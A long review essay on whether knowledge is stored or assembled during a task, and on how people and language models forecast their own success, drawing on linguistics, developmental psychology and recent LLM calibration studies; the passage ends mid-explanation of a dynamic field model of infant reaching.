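# Knowing what one can do without doing it: stored knowledge, knowledge assembled in the task, and self-assessment in people and machines

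## The question and the terms

Self-assessment of ability is a person's or machine's judgment about whether it can do something. Psychologists study it as part of metacognition, the monitoring of one's own mental processes, and have collected confidence ratings from people in laboratories for more than a century. In the 2020s computer scientists began to ask similar questions of large language models, which produce text and now also write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. The subject is related to an older dispute in linguistics, psychology and philosophy about whether knowledge of how to do something is stored in a person between uses or assembled only when the person acts.

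If a woman is asked whether she can recite the months of the year backwards, she will probably say yes within a second or two. She could have reached that answer in several ways. She may have remembered a fact about herself, for instance that she used to do this at school. She may have judged from how the task felt, because the months are familiar and there are only twelve of them. Or she may have started reciting them, December, November, October, and said yes because it was going well.

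Her yes could easily be wrong. Doctors use this task as a quick bedside test, and *Comparing performance on the Months of the Year Backwards test* (Hasemann, Duncan and colleagues, 2021) analysed recordings of older hospital patients in Edinburgh and Glasgow attempting it. All 53 patients without cognitive impairment began at December, but only 35 got back to January without error. Eleven repeated a month, and six corrected themselves along the way. Presumably nearly all of the other 18 knew the order of the months, but the researchers did not ask patients beforehand whether they could do the task, so nobody knows how many of those 18 would have said yes.

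### Two questions

Does the woman's knowledge of how to recite the months backwards exist on days when she doesn't recite them? And can she tell that she is able to do it without doing it? These are separate questions, because the knowledge could be there without her being able to inspect it. They are easy to confuse because it seems natural that she need only look for the knowledge if it is there.

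The linguist Noam Chomsky described such a case in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). He held that every speaker of a language has internalised a grammar, a system of rules that assigns structures to sentences. He thought the speaker could not become conscious of most of it, and that her reports about her own behaviour and competence "may be in error". For example, a speaker may insist that she never ends a question with a preposition, and a minute later ask, "Who is the parcel for?" If Chomsky is right, she was mistaken about a grammar she had already internalised.

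Suppose instead that a basketball player has no fixed plan stored for a free throw, and puts each one together on the spot from her stance, the weight of the ball and the sight of the hoop. If she has made about 70% of her free throws this season, she can still give herself a 70% chance on the next one and be about right. *Metacognition about the past and future* (Fleming, Massoni and colleagues, 2016) describes people who predict success at a sporting event as relying on an overall likelihood, with little or no information about the particular attempt. If the player keeps separate tallies for free throws and shots from the halfway line, she can also tell which attempts are more likely to succeed.

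The two questions are not fully independent, though. A remembered tally is also stored, so anyone who thinks that people store nothing must say that the player rebuilds the tally whenever somebody asks. The example depends only on the weaker claim that she does not store the throw.

### Competence and performance

Chomsky defined competence as "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language" and performance as "the actual use of language in concrete situations". Performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker, one with no memory limits, distractions, shifts of attention or slips. Real speech has false starts and changes of plan in mid-sentence, so the linguist, like a child learning the language, has to infer the rules from it. Chomsky also warned that a grammar describes what a speaker knows and is not a model of how she produces sentences, which a theory of performance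 has to explain.

Later writers extended the terms "competence" and "performance" well beyond language. In this wider sense, competence is the knowledge or capacity we credit a system with apart from any one use of it, and performance is what the system does on a particular occasion, under particular conditions. Task demands are whatever a test requires besides the capacity it is meant to measure. For example, reciting the months backwards requires keeping one's place while going through a familiar list in an unfamiliar direction, which is presumably why clinicians use it to test attention and working memory rather than knowledge of the months.

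A critic can object to saying that a machine has "knowledge", on the grounds that only people know things. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2025) therefore restates the distinction without that word. It defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and one who knows the material may still panic in the exam and perform badly. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on evaluating AI models, someone who wants to know whether a model can do mathematics has to set it a concrete task, such as a thousand multiplications of three-digit numbers, and infer its competence from the score. This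 inference can be wrong, because a model may score well by using a shortcut or badly because of some incidental difficulty.

Chomsky's definition and Millière and Rathkopf's are not equivalent, and the difference matters for whether knowledge exists apart from tasks. Chomsky refused to let habits or dispositions to respond count as the subject matter of linguistics; competence for him was a mental reality underneath them. A capacity to succeed under ideal conditions asks for less. A glass is fragile without containing any stored breakage, and a person could likewise have the capacity to recite the months backwards without holding anything that one would want to call a stored recitation. So someone who thinks that people assemble their knowledge in the task can accept competence in Millière and Rathkopf's sense and reject it in Chomsky's. (A good deal then hangs on which conditions count as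 ideal, and the definition alone does not settle that.)

### Before, during and after

Researchers ask for forecasts of success at three points. An in-advance forecast comes before the attempt. A forecast during the attempt can draw on the work so far. An after-the-fact forecast comes after the system has its answer but before anyone has marked it.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected all three from coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and edit code in order to finish a job. For a task *t* and a model *M*, they define the quantity they are after as

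$$P(\mathrm{IS}) = P(\text{agent}_M \text{ succeeds on } t \mid \mathcal{I})$$

where IS stands for "I succeed" and $\mathcal{I}$ is the information available at the moment of asking. Before the attempt, $\mathcal{I}$ contains the description of the problem and the existing code. During the attempt, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the agent's steps, it also contains the record of what the agent has done. Afterwards it contains the proposed change to the code. A separate agent built on the same model makes the estimate, so the "self" in this self-assessment is the model and not the particular run.

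Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked for estimates more often. In their experiment on long programming tasks, the model gave a new estimate each time it used a tool (a tool call), up to a limit of 70 calls, and a last one after it had submitted its answer.

Someone predicting her performance before doing a task may or may not have seen the task. Fleming and colleagues showed people two circles of dots and asked which held more. On every fifth trial, people stated their chance of answering correctly before the dots appeared, so they could know how they had been doing but nothing about the coming trial. The woman with the months has the whole task in view when she answers, and so does a coding agent that has read the problem. In *But I Was So Sure!*, Siedlecka and colleagues (2016) used anagrams and separately varied whether people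 rated their confidence before or after seeing a proposed solution, and before or after responding to it. If someone predicts poorly before seeing a task, that is weak evidence about how well she would predict after seeing it.

### What counts as performing

The phrase "without performing it" is also ambiguous. In full performance, the woman says all twelve months aloud. In silent rehearsal, she goes through all twelve in her head and then answers yes. She has done everything except speak, and she is reporting a result. In a partial run, she gets as far as September and extrapolates. That gives her evidence about four months, but she may stumble on one of the other eight.

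With language models, the ambiguity can change what an experiment measures, because many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer and can do the task in that text. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, looked for a capacity to assess one's own capabilities without exercising them. They asked 20 models whether they could solve problems of various kinds. On one set of mathematics problems, models trained to reason often worked through the problem when asked only whether they could solve it, and then reported how it had gone.

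Experimenters have used different methods to keep forecasters from doing the task before predicting how they will do. Barkan and colleagues allowed no hidden reasoning on their short programming tasks, because a model could otherwise solve the whole task there. Kaddour and colleagues let the in-advance forecaster read and search the code but not run or change it. Fleming and colleagues withheld the dots until after the forecast. These precautions differ in how much of the task they allow beforehand. Reading the code around a fault is the first step in fixing it, so an in-advance forecast from Kaddour and colleagues' agents may well draw on a partial attempt at the task, and perhaps on a good deal of silent work on the fix.

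It seems best to count silent rehearsal as performing the task. Doing only part of the task needs separate treatment, because it is disputed whether people and models assess themselves that way.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster can know which tasks are more likely to go well and still greatly overestimate its chances overall. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) distinguish sensitivity from bias. Sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates her correct responses from her incorrect ones, and bias is her general level of confidence, whether or not she is correct. Applied to forecasts, sensitivity is discrimination and upward bias is overconfidence.

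Suppose a system attempts ten tasks and succeeds at three. Beforehand, it forecast a 0.9 probability of success for each of those three and 0.8 for each of the seven it failed.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Each point on the curve corresponds to a threshold, and forecasts at or above that threshold are labelled "confident". The vertical axis shows the share of successes labelled confident, and the horizontal axis shows the share of failures labelled confident. Lowering the threshold traces out the curve. Above 0.9, no forecast is confident, so the curve starts at the bottom left corner. At 0.9, all three successes and none of the failures are confident, so the curve goes straight up to the top left. At 0.8, every forecast is confident, so the curve runs across to the top right. The area under it is the whole square,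 so AUROC is 1.

A quicker way to get the same number is to pair every success with every failure and take the share of pairs in which the success had the higher forecast, counting a tie as half. Here the success had the higher forecast in all 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. Random forecasts would get about half the pairs right, so 0.5 is chance.

Overconfidence is the mean forecast minus the actual success rate:

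$$\frac{3(0.9) + 7(0.8)}{10} - \frac{3}{10} = 0.83 - 0.30 = 0.53$$

The system ranks its tasks perfectly but overrates its chances by 53 percentage points. A system that forecast 0.3 for all ten tasks would have zero overconfidence, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because every pair would be a tie.

Which fault does more harm depends on how the forecasts are used. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models contracts that paid $1 for a success and cost $1 for a failure, so a contract was worth taking only if the chance of success was above one half. If the system in the example trusted its forecasts, it would accept all ten tasks and lose $4. If it learned to accept only the tasks it rated at 0.9, it would make $3. Its forecasts already contain the information it needs, but they are too high overall. The system that forecasts 0.3 for every task would decline them all and earn nothing,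 and rescaling its forecasts would not help.

A system can be overconfident and also poor at predicting which tasks it will succeed at. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, the advance forecasts of Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 99% over 100 programming tasks, but it succeeded at 22%, giving an overconfidence of 0.77 and an AUROC of 0.53. Overconfidence can also be negative. In *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments*, Otomo and Kawachi (2026) had 26 people look for a target among six striped patches and found them underconfident both before and after the trials. People with higher average confidence also had higher average accuracy, but a person's more confident forecasts did not reliably go with better results. Anyone who claims that forecasts "track" success therefore has to specify whether the forecasts distinguish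 more accurate people from less accurate ones or one person's good attempts from their bad ones.

AUROC also depends on the tasks. Fleming and Lau warn that the same person will seem to have better sensitivity on an easy task than on a hard one. If a test mixes trivial problems with impossible ones, a forecaster can score highly just by telling them apart. By contrast, the people judging dots faced trials that were all equally hard by design, and their advance forecasts had an AUROC indistinguishable from 0.5. Fleming and colleagues point out that the best strategy in such a setting is to state one's average success rate every time.

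### Six views

There are three main views of what a person has between uses of her knowledge. On the storage view, the order of the months and whatever it takes to reverse it are stored in her all along, though a bad test or a bad day can hide them. On the assembly view, she puts the recitation together as she speaks, out of body, memory, perception and the task itself, with no fixed plan beforehand. This is known as soft assembly. On intermediate views, she stores something, perhaps the forward order of the months, and assembles the rest during the task.

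Views of self-knowledge differ on how she comes to answer yes. She may already have a belief about what she can do, and consult it without thinking about the months. She may infer the answer from cues, such as how familiar the task feels or how quickly "November" comes to mind. Or she may do the first part of the task and judge from how it goes.

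## The view that knowledge is stored and a task can hide it

### Nested sentences

The most influential argument for the storage view begins with sentences that English speakers fail to understand. One of Chomsky's examples, slightly shortened, is "The man who the boy who the students recognised pointed out is my friend."

Most people get lost around "recognised pointed out" in "The man who the boy who the students recognised pointed out is my friend", though the sentence only repeats a construction they easily understand when it is used once. English lets a speaker put a clause after a noun to specify which one she means, so "The man is my friend" can become "The man who the boy pointed out is my friend". Specifying which boy in the same way gives the harder sentence. With a pencil, a reader can work it out from the innermost clause outwards: the students recognised a boy, that boy pointed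 out a man, and that man is my friend.

The trouble seems to come from the word order. A listener hears three nouns (man, boy, students) before any verb, and then has to match the verbs to the nouns in reverse. Hardly anyone struggles with "The students recognised the boy who pointed out the man who is my friend", which also has two added clauses, because the listener can deal with each noun before hearing the next.

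Chomsky therefore distinguished grammatical sentences from acceptable ones. Whether a sentence is grammatical depends on the rules a speaker knows, which are part of competence. An acceptable sentence is one that people find natural and understand at once, which is a matter of performance. He thought that nobody could formulate a rule of English that would make the hard sentences ungrammatical. Limiting how often a speaker may reuse a rule wouldn't work, for instance, because equally bad sentences can arise from several different rules used once each.

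Miller and Chomsky (1963), in *Finitary Models of Language Users*, made the argument more precise by comparing two machines. Machine M stores the rules of a grammar but has too little working memory to apply them to every sentence. Machine M* is designed to handle only the sentences that M can handle in practice. The two behave identically until they are given more memory. M can then handle more sentences without further instruction, but M* has to be redesigned. Miller and Chomsky thought that people are like M. A person can, for example, know the rules of arithmetic perfectly and still be unable to do long sums in her head.

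They measured the strain on memory by the degree of self-embedding, which is roughly how many times a phrase sits inside another phrase of the same kind with words on both sides of it. If we count whole sentences and added clauses as the same kind, "The man who the boy pointed out is my friend" has degree 1 and the hard sentence has degree 2. For a simple class of grammars, Miller and Chomsky described a procedure that takes a grammar *G* and a number *m* and produces a device that can interpret sentences up to degree *m* as *G* does. Raising *m* from 1 to 2 lets the device interpret the hard sentence without changing *G*.

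This is a good argument that speakers have something more general than a list of the sentences they can follow by ear, but it is weaker on what that something is. Miller and Chomsky took it as known that people improve when they get memory aids, and reported no experiment on it. Also, a reader with a pencil may not be doing what a listener with more memory would do. She may be solving a puzzle, using the easy constructions she knows and some general ingenuity. Someone who holds the assembly view could say that she put her understanding of the sentence together while working on it.

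### Children and infants

Developmental psychologists used similar reasoning against Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who thought that children acquire basic concepts in stages. In one of his tests, an adult sets out two equal rows of counters, spreads one row out, and asks the child whether one row now has more. Children under about six often choose the longer row. Piaget concluded that they do not yet understand that rearranging objects does not change their number.

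However, the child also has to work out what the adult means by "more", and why the adult is asking about something they have both just seen. Rochel Gelman's *Logical Capacity of Very Young Children* (1972) avoided these demands with a magic game. Children aged three and over saw two plates, one with a row of two toy mice and the other with a row of three. Gelman called one plate the winner without mentioning number, then covered and shuffled the plates and let the children find the winner. After several rounds, she secretly changed the winning row by altering its spacing or by adding or removing a mouse. When only the spacing had changed, the children generally still accepted the plate as the winner. When a mouse had gone, they were surprised, and many said it was missing or looked for it.

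So even three-year-olds treated the number of mice on the plate as what mattered and their spacing as irrelevant. But Gelman's rows were also very short. A child who can keep track of three mice may not know whether spreading out eight counters changes how many there are, so part of the improvement could come from the question about number being easier.

Infants cannot answer questions, so Piaget tested whether they know that a hidden object still exists by watching whether they search for it. They rarely do before about eight months. Older infants who do search often make the A-not-B error, returning to an old hiding place after watching an adult hide the object in a new one. But searching requires an infant to plan a movement and remove a cover as well as to know that the object is there.

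Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman (1985), in *Object Permanence in Five-Month-Old Infants*, used a task that required infants only to look. They showed infants a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees like a drawbridge, until the infants grew bored with it. Then they placed a box behind the screen. In one event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped when it reached the box. In the other, the screen swung all the way over, through the space where the box should have been. The infants looked longer at this impossible event, although they had already grown bored with the full swing. In a control experiment, the researchers put the box beside the screen, where it could not block the screen's movement, and the results supported their reading that infants expected the hidden box to stop the screen.

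Susan Rivera, Ann Wakeley and Jonas Langer (1999) disputed this in *The Drawbridge Phenomenon*. They left out the first stage, in which the infants became bored with the full swing. Infants still looked longer at the full swing when a box was in the way, but they did so just as much without the box. Rivera and colleagues concluded that infants simply prefer to watch more movement. Their result makes the drawbridge experiment much weaker evidence that infants think hidden things persist, since a preference for movement would also produce long looks, but it doesn't show that infants think hidden things vanish.

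### The inference

These arguments have the same form. Suppose that a system succeeds at a task only if it has the competence *C* and also meets each of the task's other demands, *D*₁ to *D*ₙ:

$$\text{success} \iff C \wedge D_1 \wedge D_2 \wedge \dots \wedge D_n$$

A failure shows that something on the right is missing, but not what. The experimenter therefore designs a version of the task that still requires *C* but drops some of the demands. If the system now succeeds, it had *C* all along, and the dropped demands were hiding it.

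(Real success is a matter of degree, so the formula is a simplification.) The inference holds only if the new version still requires *C*. Rivera and colleagues object that the drawbridge test doesn't require *C*.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, distinguish lowering a test's demands from making it easier. In a test of arithmetic, using smaller numbers makes the problems easier, while replacing a story about apples with bare figures lowers the demands, because understanding stories is not part of arithmetic. By this standard, Gelman partly lowered the demands and partly made the test easier.

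### Fair tests for language models

In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, Chaz Firestone (2020) applied this reasoning to machines, mainly image classifiers. He recommended giving machines human limits, giving people the machines' limits, or fitting the task to each. For example, classifiers have to choose from a fixed list of labels, so when they confidently label some pictures that look like meaningless patterns to people, this may not mean that they see very differently from us. When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone gave people a restricted choice of labels and asked them to guess the machine's answer, people picked it more often than chance.

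A similar dispute arose over nested sentences. Millière and Rathkopf recount that Yair Lakretz and colleagues found people better than language models at matching subjects to distant verbs across nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen objected that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen the test sentences with no introduction. When he put a few worked examples before the test sentences, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any the people were given. A handful of examples seems too few to teach English agreement from scratch. They could still have taught the models something, but the people had also received training.

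Hu and Frank asked whether extra demands hurt weaker models more, as they seem to hurt younger children more. They tested 13 openly available models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models are small and old by 2026 standards, and none had been trained to follow instructions. Each model took four tests, each in a high-demand and a low-demand version.

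On two of the tests, the model either had to write the answer itself or had only to give the right answer a higher probability than the listed alternatives. One involved completing patterns of digits. The other used trick questions, such as the price of a coat if a chair and a coat together cost $13 and the chair costs $10 more. (The tempting answer is $3, and the right one is $1.50.)

The other two tests concerned language. In the high-demand version of the grammar test, the researchers asked the model which of two sentences was more correct, for example "Rachelle had bought that chair" or "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the low-demand version, they checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. They tested prediction of the last word of a passage in the same two ways. A wrong answer to the grammar question is even harder to interpret because the model may be unable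 to report on itself.

Where the score was a share of correct answers, they defined the demand gap as a difference in log odds:

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{low}}}{1-p_{\text{low}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{high}}}{1-p_{\text{high}}}$$

where $p_{\text{low}}$ is accuracy on the low-demand version and $p_{\text{high}}$ is accuracy on the high-demand version. To take invented figures, a small model that scores 70% and 30% has a gap of about 1.7, and a large one that scores 90% and 80% has a gap of about 0.8.

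In all four tests, the gap tended to be smaller in larger models. The main exception was the Pythia family, where it stayed roughly flat on three of the tests. Hu and Frank suspect this is because Pythia was trained on about a tenth as much text as the others. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B at ten stages of its training, on the digit patterns and word prediction. The low-demand versions showed ability earlier in training than the high-demand ones.

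Some of the four tests are better evidence than others that task demands hide competence. A model that knows nothing will get about half of the two-way choices right by luck, but almost none of the written answers, so it will show a large gap without having any hidden competence. The trick questions have a further problem. The larger models strongly favoured the tempting answer, while the smaller ones slightly favoured the right answer over the tempting one but favoured odd answers much more than either. That slight preference is poor evidence of a hidden ability to reflect, because the smaller models had not yet learned to favour the tempting answer. The grammar test is the most convincing, since luck gives 50% on both versions and models still did better when they weren't asked a question.

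Even output probabilities may not be the purest test of competence. He, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, applied probes to models' internal activations and got different results from those based on output probabilities. They also found that training a model to follow instructions improved its performance but had little effect on what the probes detected. The storage view would predict this if the probes measure competence. It isn't clear that they do, because, as Millière and Rathkopf point out, a probe can detect information that has little effect on what the network does.

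### Other things that can hide a competence

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary factors" for anything outside a competence that can make a competent system fail. Task demands are one such factor, and a shortage of computation is another. A model that has to answer at once may fail a problem that it solves when it can write out intermediate steps. A model built by Jonas Geiping and colleagues instead takes extra steps internally, without producing text. Millière and Rathkopf gave this model a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and then needed larger jars because something was too big. With few internal steps, the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big. With more steps and no further training, it favoured "glow sticks".

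Interference inside a network can also hide a competence. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, which is the arithmetic of a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. The network first memorised the answers to its training problems. It then developed a general method, but for a while the memorised answers still got in the way, and it did badly on new problems until further training removed them. A critic might say that a method so easily disrupted is just a fragile one. Millière and Rathkopf reply that researchers can isolate the part of the network that carries out the general method and see that it works. To my mind this is about as close as anyone has come to observing a stored competence directly, though such cases are rare. *(Nobody can yet do the same for most of what a large language model does.)*

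Millière and Rathkopf also warn against denying that a system is competent just because it succeeds in an unfamiliar way. If a model learns a general method of addition that differs from the one people use, it can still add. They think many linguists of Chomsky's school would make this mistake by saying that language models lack real syntactic competence because they are statistical systems trained to predict the next word. In reply, they point to growing evidence that models represent the hierarchical structure of sentences internally. This is a fair reply if competence is a general capacity to succeed, but it's less effective against Chomsky's stricter notion.

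### Can a failure ever count against competence?

If task demands can always explain a failure, it seems no failure could show that a competence is missing. Someone defending a model could blame the wording of a question, then the model's memory, then a lack of examples. Millière and Rathkopf's definition of competence makes this worry worse. The 2026 version of their paper replaces ideal conditions with fair ones, in which auxiliary factors don't interfere. If any cause of failure can count as an auxiliary factor, every system is competent at everything under this definition.

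They do restrict what qualifies as a task demand. It has to lower performance, which somebody can check by removing it, and it has to be conceptually separate from the competence. A student's difficulty with carrying digits doesn't excuse her bad arithmetic, because carrying is part of the arithmetic. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, add that an excuse should explain the failure better than the absence of the capacity would. Their example is the trouble that language models have had counting the letter r in "strawberry". Models receive text in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and don't see the individual letters, so the failure resembles bad eyesight more than bad reasoning. This excuse holds only if models do better when they receive the letters separately.

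Some invented numbers show why it matters that the excuse comes with a prediction. Suppose we think it equally likely that a model has a competence and that it lacks it. If it has the competence, there is a 30% chance that the demands of the test will make it fail anyway. If it lacks the competence, there is a 95% chance that it will fail. It fails, and the probability that it is competent drops to

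$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.95} = 0.24$$

Now the model's defender names a demand, removes it, and agrees that a competent model would fail the new test only 5% of the time. Suppose an incompetent model would still pass only 5% of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it is competent rises to about 86%. If it fails again, the probability falls to about 2%. But if the defender decides after the second failure that a competent model would very probably have failed that test too, the failure is equally likely either way, and the probability stays at 24%. Excuses invented after a test make it worthless as evidence, including as evidence for competence.

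The memory explanation of nested sentences mostly passes this kind of check. It predicts that nested clauses will be hard to understand and that clauses placed one after another will not, and Chomsky thought this was the pattern. But limited memory alone would not explain another observation he considered, that putting a phrase inside another of its own kind is harder to follow than other nesting. He suggested that listeners find it hard to start a mental procedure while they are in the middle of the same procedure. This is plausible, but it would need a separate test.

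A dispute about analogies shows how hard it can be to test whether a task is hiding an ability. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu found that language models could solve puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell scrambled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb and colleagues blamed the need to count positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, and reported that models that could write and run code solved the new puzzles. Letting the models use code was the right sort of test, but writing a program may help with more than the counting.

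### Success without competence

Besides the student who cheats, Millière and Rathkopf give another example of success without competence, a model that answers addition problems from a giant table of memorised sums. It could get every question on a test right and still be unable to add two numbers that aren't in the table.

In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) propose a way to catch such cases. They generate unlimited problems of any size from one rule, and word each problem in more than one way without changing the answer. They count a model as competent only if it is right every time. In their main test, the model reads a shuffled list of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and then answers a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends of the line. The line has between 4 and 1,024 people. The second wording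 turns some of the statements around ("Bob is behind Amy") and reshuffles the list.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right about 98% of the time with 4 people. With 1,024 people, it scored 77.5% on the original wording but got both wordings right in only 56.8% of pairs. In nearly a third of pairs, it was right on one wording and wrong on the other. Average scores can hide this inconsistency. Over all sizes, GPT-5-mini scored 70% on one wording and 72% on the other, but it got both right in only 54.6% of pairs. The two averages were close because its changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancelled out.

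Even a perfect score would not have shown that a model can reason along a chain. The person at the front appears in only one statement, as the one in front, so a model could answer from that statement and ignore the other thousand or so. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge this shortcut.

It is less clear that models which fail Jiang and Zhai's condition lack the competence. On the same problems in the original wording, with up to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 scored 77.1% when it had to answer without reasoning first and 99.9% when it could reason at length. Miller and Chomsky's machine M similarly improves with more working space and no new instruction. More reasoning did not remove every failure, however. In a separate test with 2,048 people, the model's accuracy with the most reasoning was 94% on the original wording and 65% on the other. Jiang and Zhai take the distinction between competence and performance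 from Chomsky, but the speakers he describes would fail their condition. People who understand "The students recognised the boy who pointed out the man who is my friend" get lost when the same clauses are nested. By Jiang and Zhai's standard they would not be competent in English, but Chomsky used sentences like these to argue that they are.

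## The view that knowledge is assembled in the task

The developmental psychologists Esther Thelen and Linda Smith thought that the question of what an infant really knows, apart from any task, has no answer. Someone who holds the storage view, by contrast, can say that an infant really knows where a hidden toy is and that reaching is a poor test of that knowledge. In *Dynamic Systems Theories*, Thelen and Smith criticise their colleagues for looking for fixed structures that "underlie performance" at each age, and cite work by Gelman and by Spelke among their examples. They compare development to a mountain stream, in which a whirlpool can stay in one place for days although the stream contains no plan for one.

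Smith (2005), in *Cognition as a dynamic system*, asks whether ten-month-old infants know something different when they search in the wrong place than when they search in the right one, and answers that "in the moment, they clearly do". She treats knowing as an event that perceiving, remembering and acting produce together, and that may be different a minute later. If she is right, an infant who finds a toy in one version of a task and misses it in another has no settled state of knowledge underlying both results.

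This is soft assembly. Spencer, Austin and Schutte (2012), in *Contributions of dynamic systems theory to cognitive development*, describe the components of behaviour as free to combine differently from moment to moment, depending on the context, the task and the individual's developmental history. For example, a baseball fielder running to catch a high ball doesn't have to work out where it will land. She can run so that the ball seems to rise at a steady speed, and this will bring her to the right place. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* describes the fielder, the ball and the relation between them as making up a device for that one task. Thelen herself compared soft assembly to jazz musicians improvising. (Good improvisers have usually practised for years, so the comparison leaves room for a good deal of storage.)

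Smith's argument against stored concepts begins with how cats walk. A cat moves its legs in the same alternating pattern on grass, hills and rubble, and even with one leg in a cast, but its muscles have to fire quite differently in each case. Physiologists explained the pattern by a central pattern generator, a circuit that produces the rhythm. They placed it in the spinal cord because cats could still walk on a treadmill after surgeons had cut the connection between spinal cord and brain. Smith replies that a constant circuit can't explain how a cat copes with rubble. Something else must explain that, and she sees no reason to suppose that the circuit exists as well. She makes the same argument about the object concept, Piaget's term for the belief that objects go on existing when one isn't seeing or touching them.

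The last step does not follow. A circuit could produce the basic rhythm while feedback from the legs adjusted it to the ground. Likewise, an infant could believe each time that the toy is still there, but need a different arm movement to get it. The argument does show that a stored concept would be only part of the explanation for what the infant does.

### Reaching back to A

The group's main evidence comes from the A-not-B error. In the usual version, an adult hides a toy under one of two lids, at place A, and the infant finds it after a wait of three to five seconds. After several repetitions, the adult hides the toy under the other lid, at place B. Infants of eight to ten months typically reach back to A, while those over a year old usually reach to B. Piaget concluded that the younger infants lacked the object concept.

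*Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* describes a study by Harris in which ten-month-olds who had to wait five seconds before searching made more errors than those who could search at once. If a missing concept caused these errors, the wait should not matter much, because an infant's general beliefs about objects presumably don't change in five seconds.

Smith, Thelen and their colleagues then removed the hidden toy. In this version, two identical objects stay in full view. The experimenter picks up the one at A and waves it, waits three seconds, and pushes both within the infant's reach. After six rounds at A, the experimenter waves the object at B instead. Clearfield, Dineva and colleagues (2009) report in *Cue salience and infant perseverative reaching* that 80% of infants aged eight to ten months typically reach back to A in this task. They can't be making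 this error because they fail to understand that a hidden object still exists, since no object is hidden. This is probably the group's best result against Piaget, although the error with a hidden toy might still have a different cause.

Other changes make the error come and go:

- **The cue.** Clearfield and colleagues varied how noticeable the signal at B was, and let infants reach either at once or after three seconds. Infants made fewer errors without the delay, and after the delay it took a more striking cue to bring them to B. As Spencer and colleagues report, infants reached back to A even with no delay if the cue was weak.
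- **Posture.** Infants sat during the A trials and then stood to watch the hiding at B, to wait and to search. Even eight- and ten-month-olds now searched correctly. Other kinds of distraction did not have this effect, so it probably wasn't just the interruption that helped.
- **The weight of the arms.** Some infants wore wrist weights for the A trials and not for the B trials, and others the reverse. In both cases they reached correctly, as if they were two or three months older. The group had not yet published this experiment in full when Smith described it.
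- **The number of A trials.** Experimenters gave infants more or fewer turns at A before switching, and long runs made the error more likely. The developmental neuroscientist Adele Diamond disputes that the number matters when it is small. Diamond, in *Looking closely at infants' performance and experimental procedures in the A-not-B task*, accepts an effect for 8 to 15 reaches but finds none between one and three, or even between two and five.

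The results on posture and weight are the most surprising, because neither standing up nor wearing a wrist weight gives an infant any information about where the toy is. Smith's explanation is that the infant remembers from the A trials how to move her arm from a particular position. When her position or the weight of her arm changes, the memory no longer matches her situation, so it no longer makes her more likely to reach towards A.

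### The dynamic field model

Thelen, Schöner and colleagues (2001), in *The dynamics of embodiment*, turned this explanation into a mathematical model. It represents the infant's plan to reach as a curve. Positions along the curve stand for directions, with A on one side and B on the other, and the height of the curve at each position is the activation of a plan to reach that way. Schöner, in *Dynamic Field Theory*, gives the equation for how such a curve changes over time as

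$$\tau\,\dot{u}(x,t) = -u(x,t) + h + S(x,t) + \int w(x-x')\,\sigma(u(x',t))\,dx'$$

Here $u(x,t)$ is the activation for direction $x$ at time $t$, and $\dot{u}$ is its rate of change. A larger time constant $\tau$ makes activation change more slowly. The terms $-u + h$ return activation to a resting level $h$ when there is no other input. The resting level is negative, which puts it below the threshold of about zero at which a plan begins to affect other plans.

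The input $S$ is whatever raises activation from outside the field. Suppose the resting level is −5 and we ignore the last term. An input of 3 at some direction brings activation there to −2, which is still below threshold. An input of 6 brings it to 1.

The last term describes how plans affect each other. The function $\sigma$ is close to 0 for a plan well below threshold and close to 1 for a plan well above it, so only active plans have much influence. The function $w$ is positive for directions close together and negative for directions far apart. A strongly active plan to reach left therefore supports plans to reach in nearly the same direction and suppresses a plan to reach right. The integral sums these influences over all directions. When they are strong enough, they produce a single sharp peak, whose position gives the direction of the reach.

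In the infant task, $S$ has three parts. The two lids provide a steady input at A and B because they are things to reach for. Hiding the toy, or waving an object, provides a brief input at one of them. Each reach also leaves a memory trace that adds a little activation in the same direction on later trials.

On the first B trial, the curve starts slightly higher at A because of the earlier reaches there. The cue produces a tall peak at B, which starts to sink when the cue stops, while the trace at A stays. The experimenter then pushes the lids within reach, which Clearfield and colleagues represent as a boost that raises the whole curve equally. The higher side tends to cross the threshold first and suppress the other, so the infant reaches to A if the peak at B has sunk far enough.

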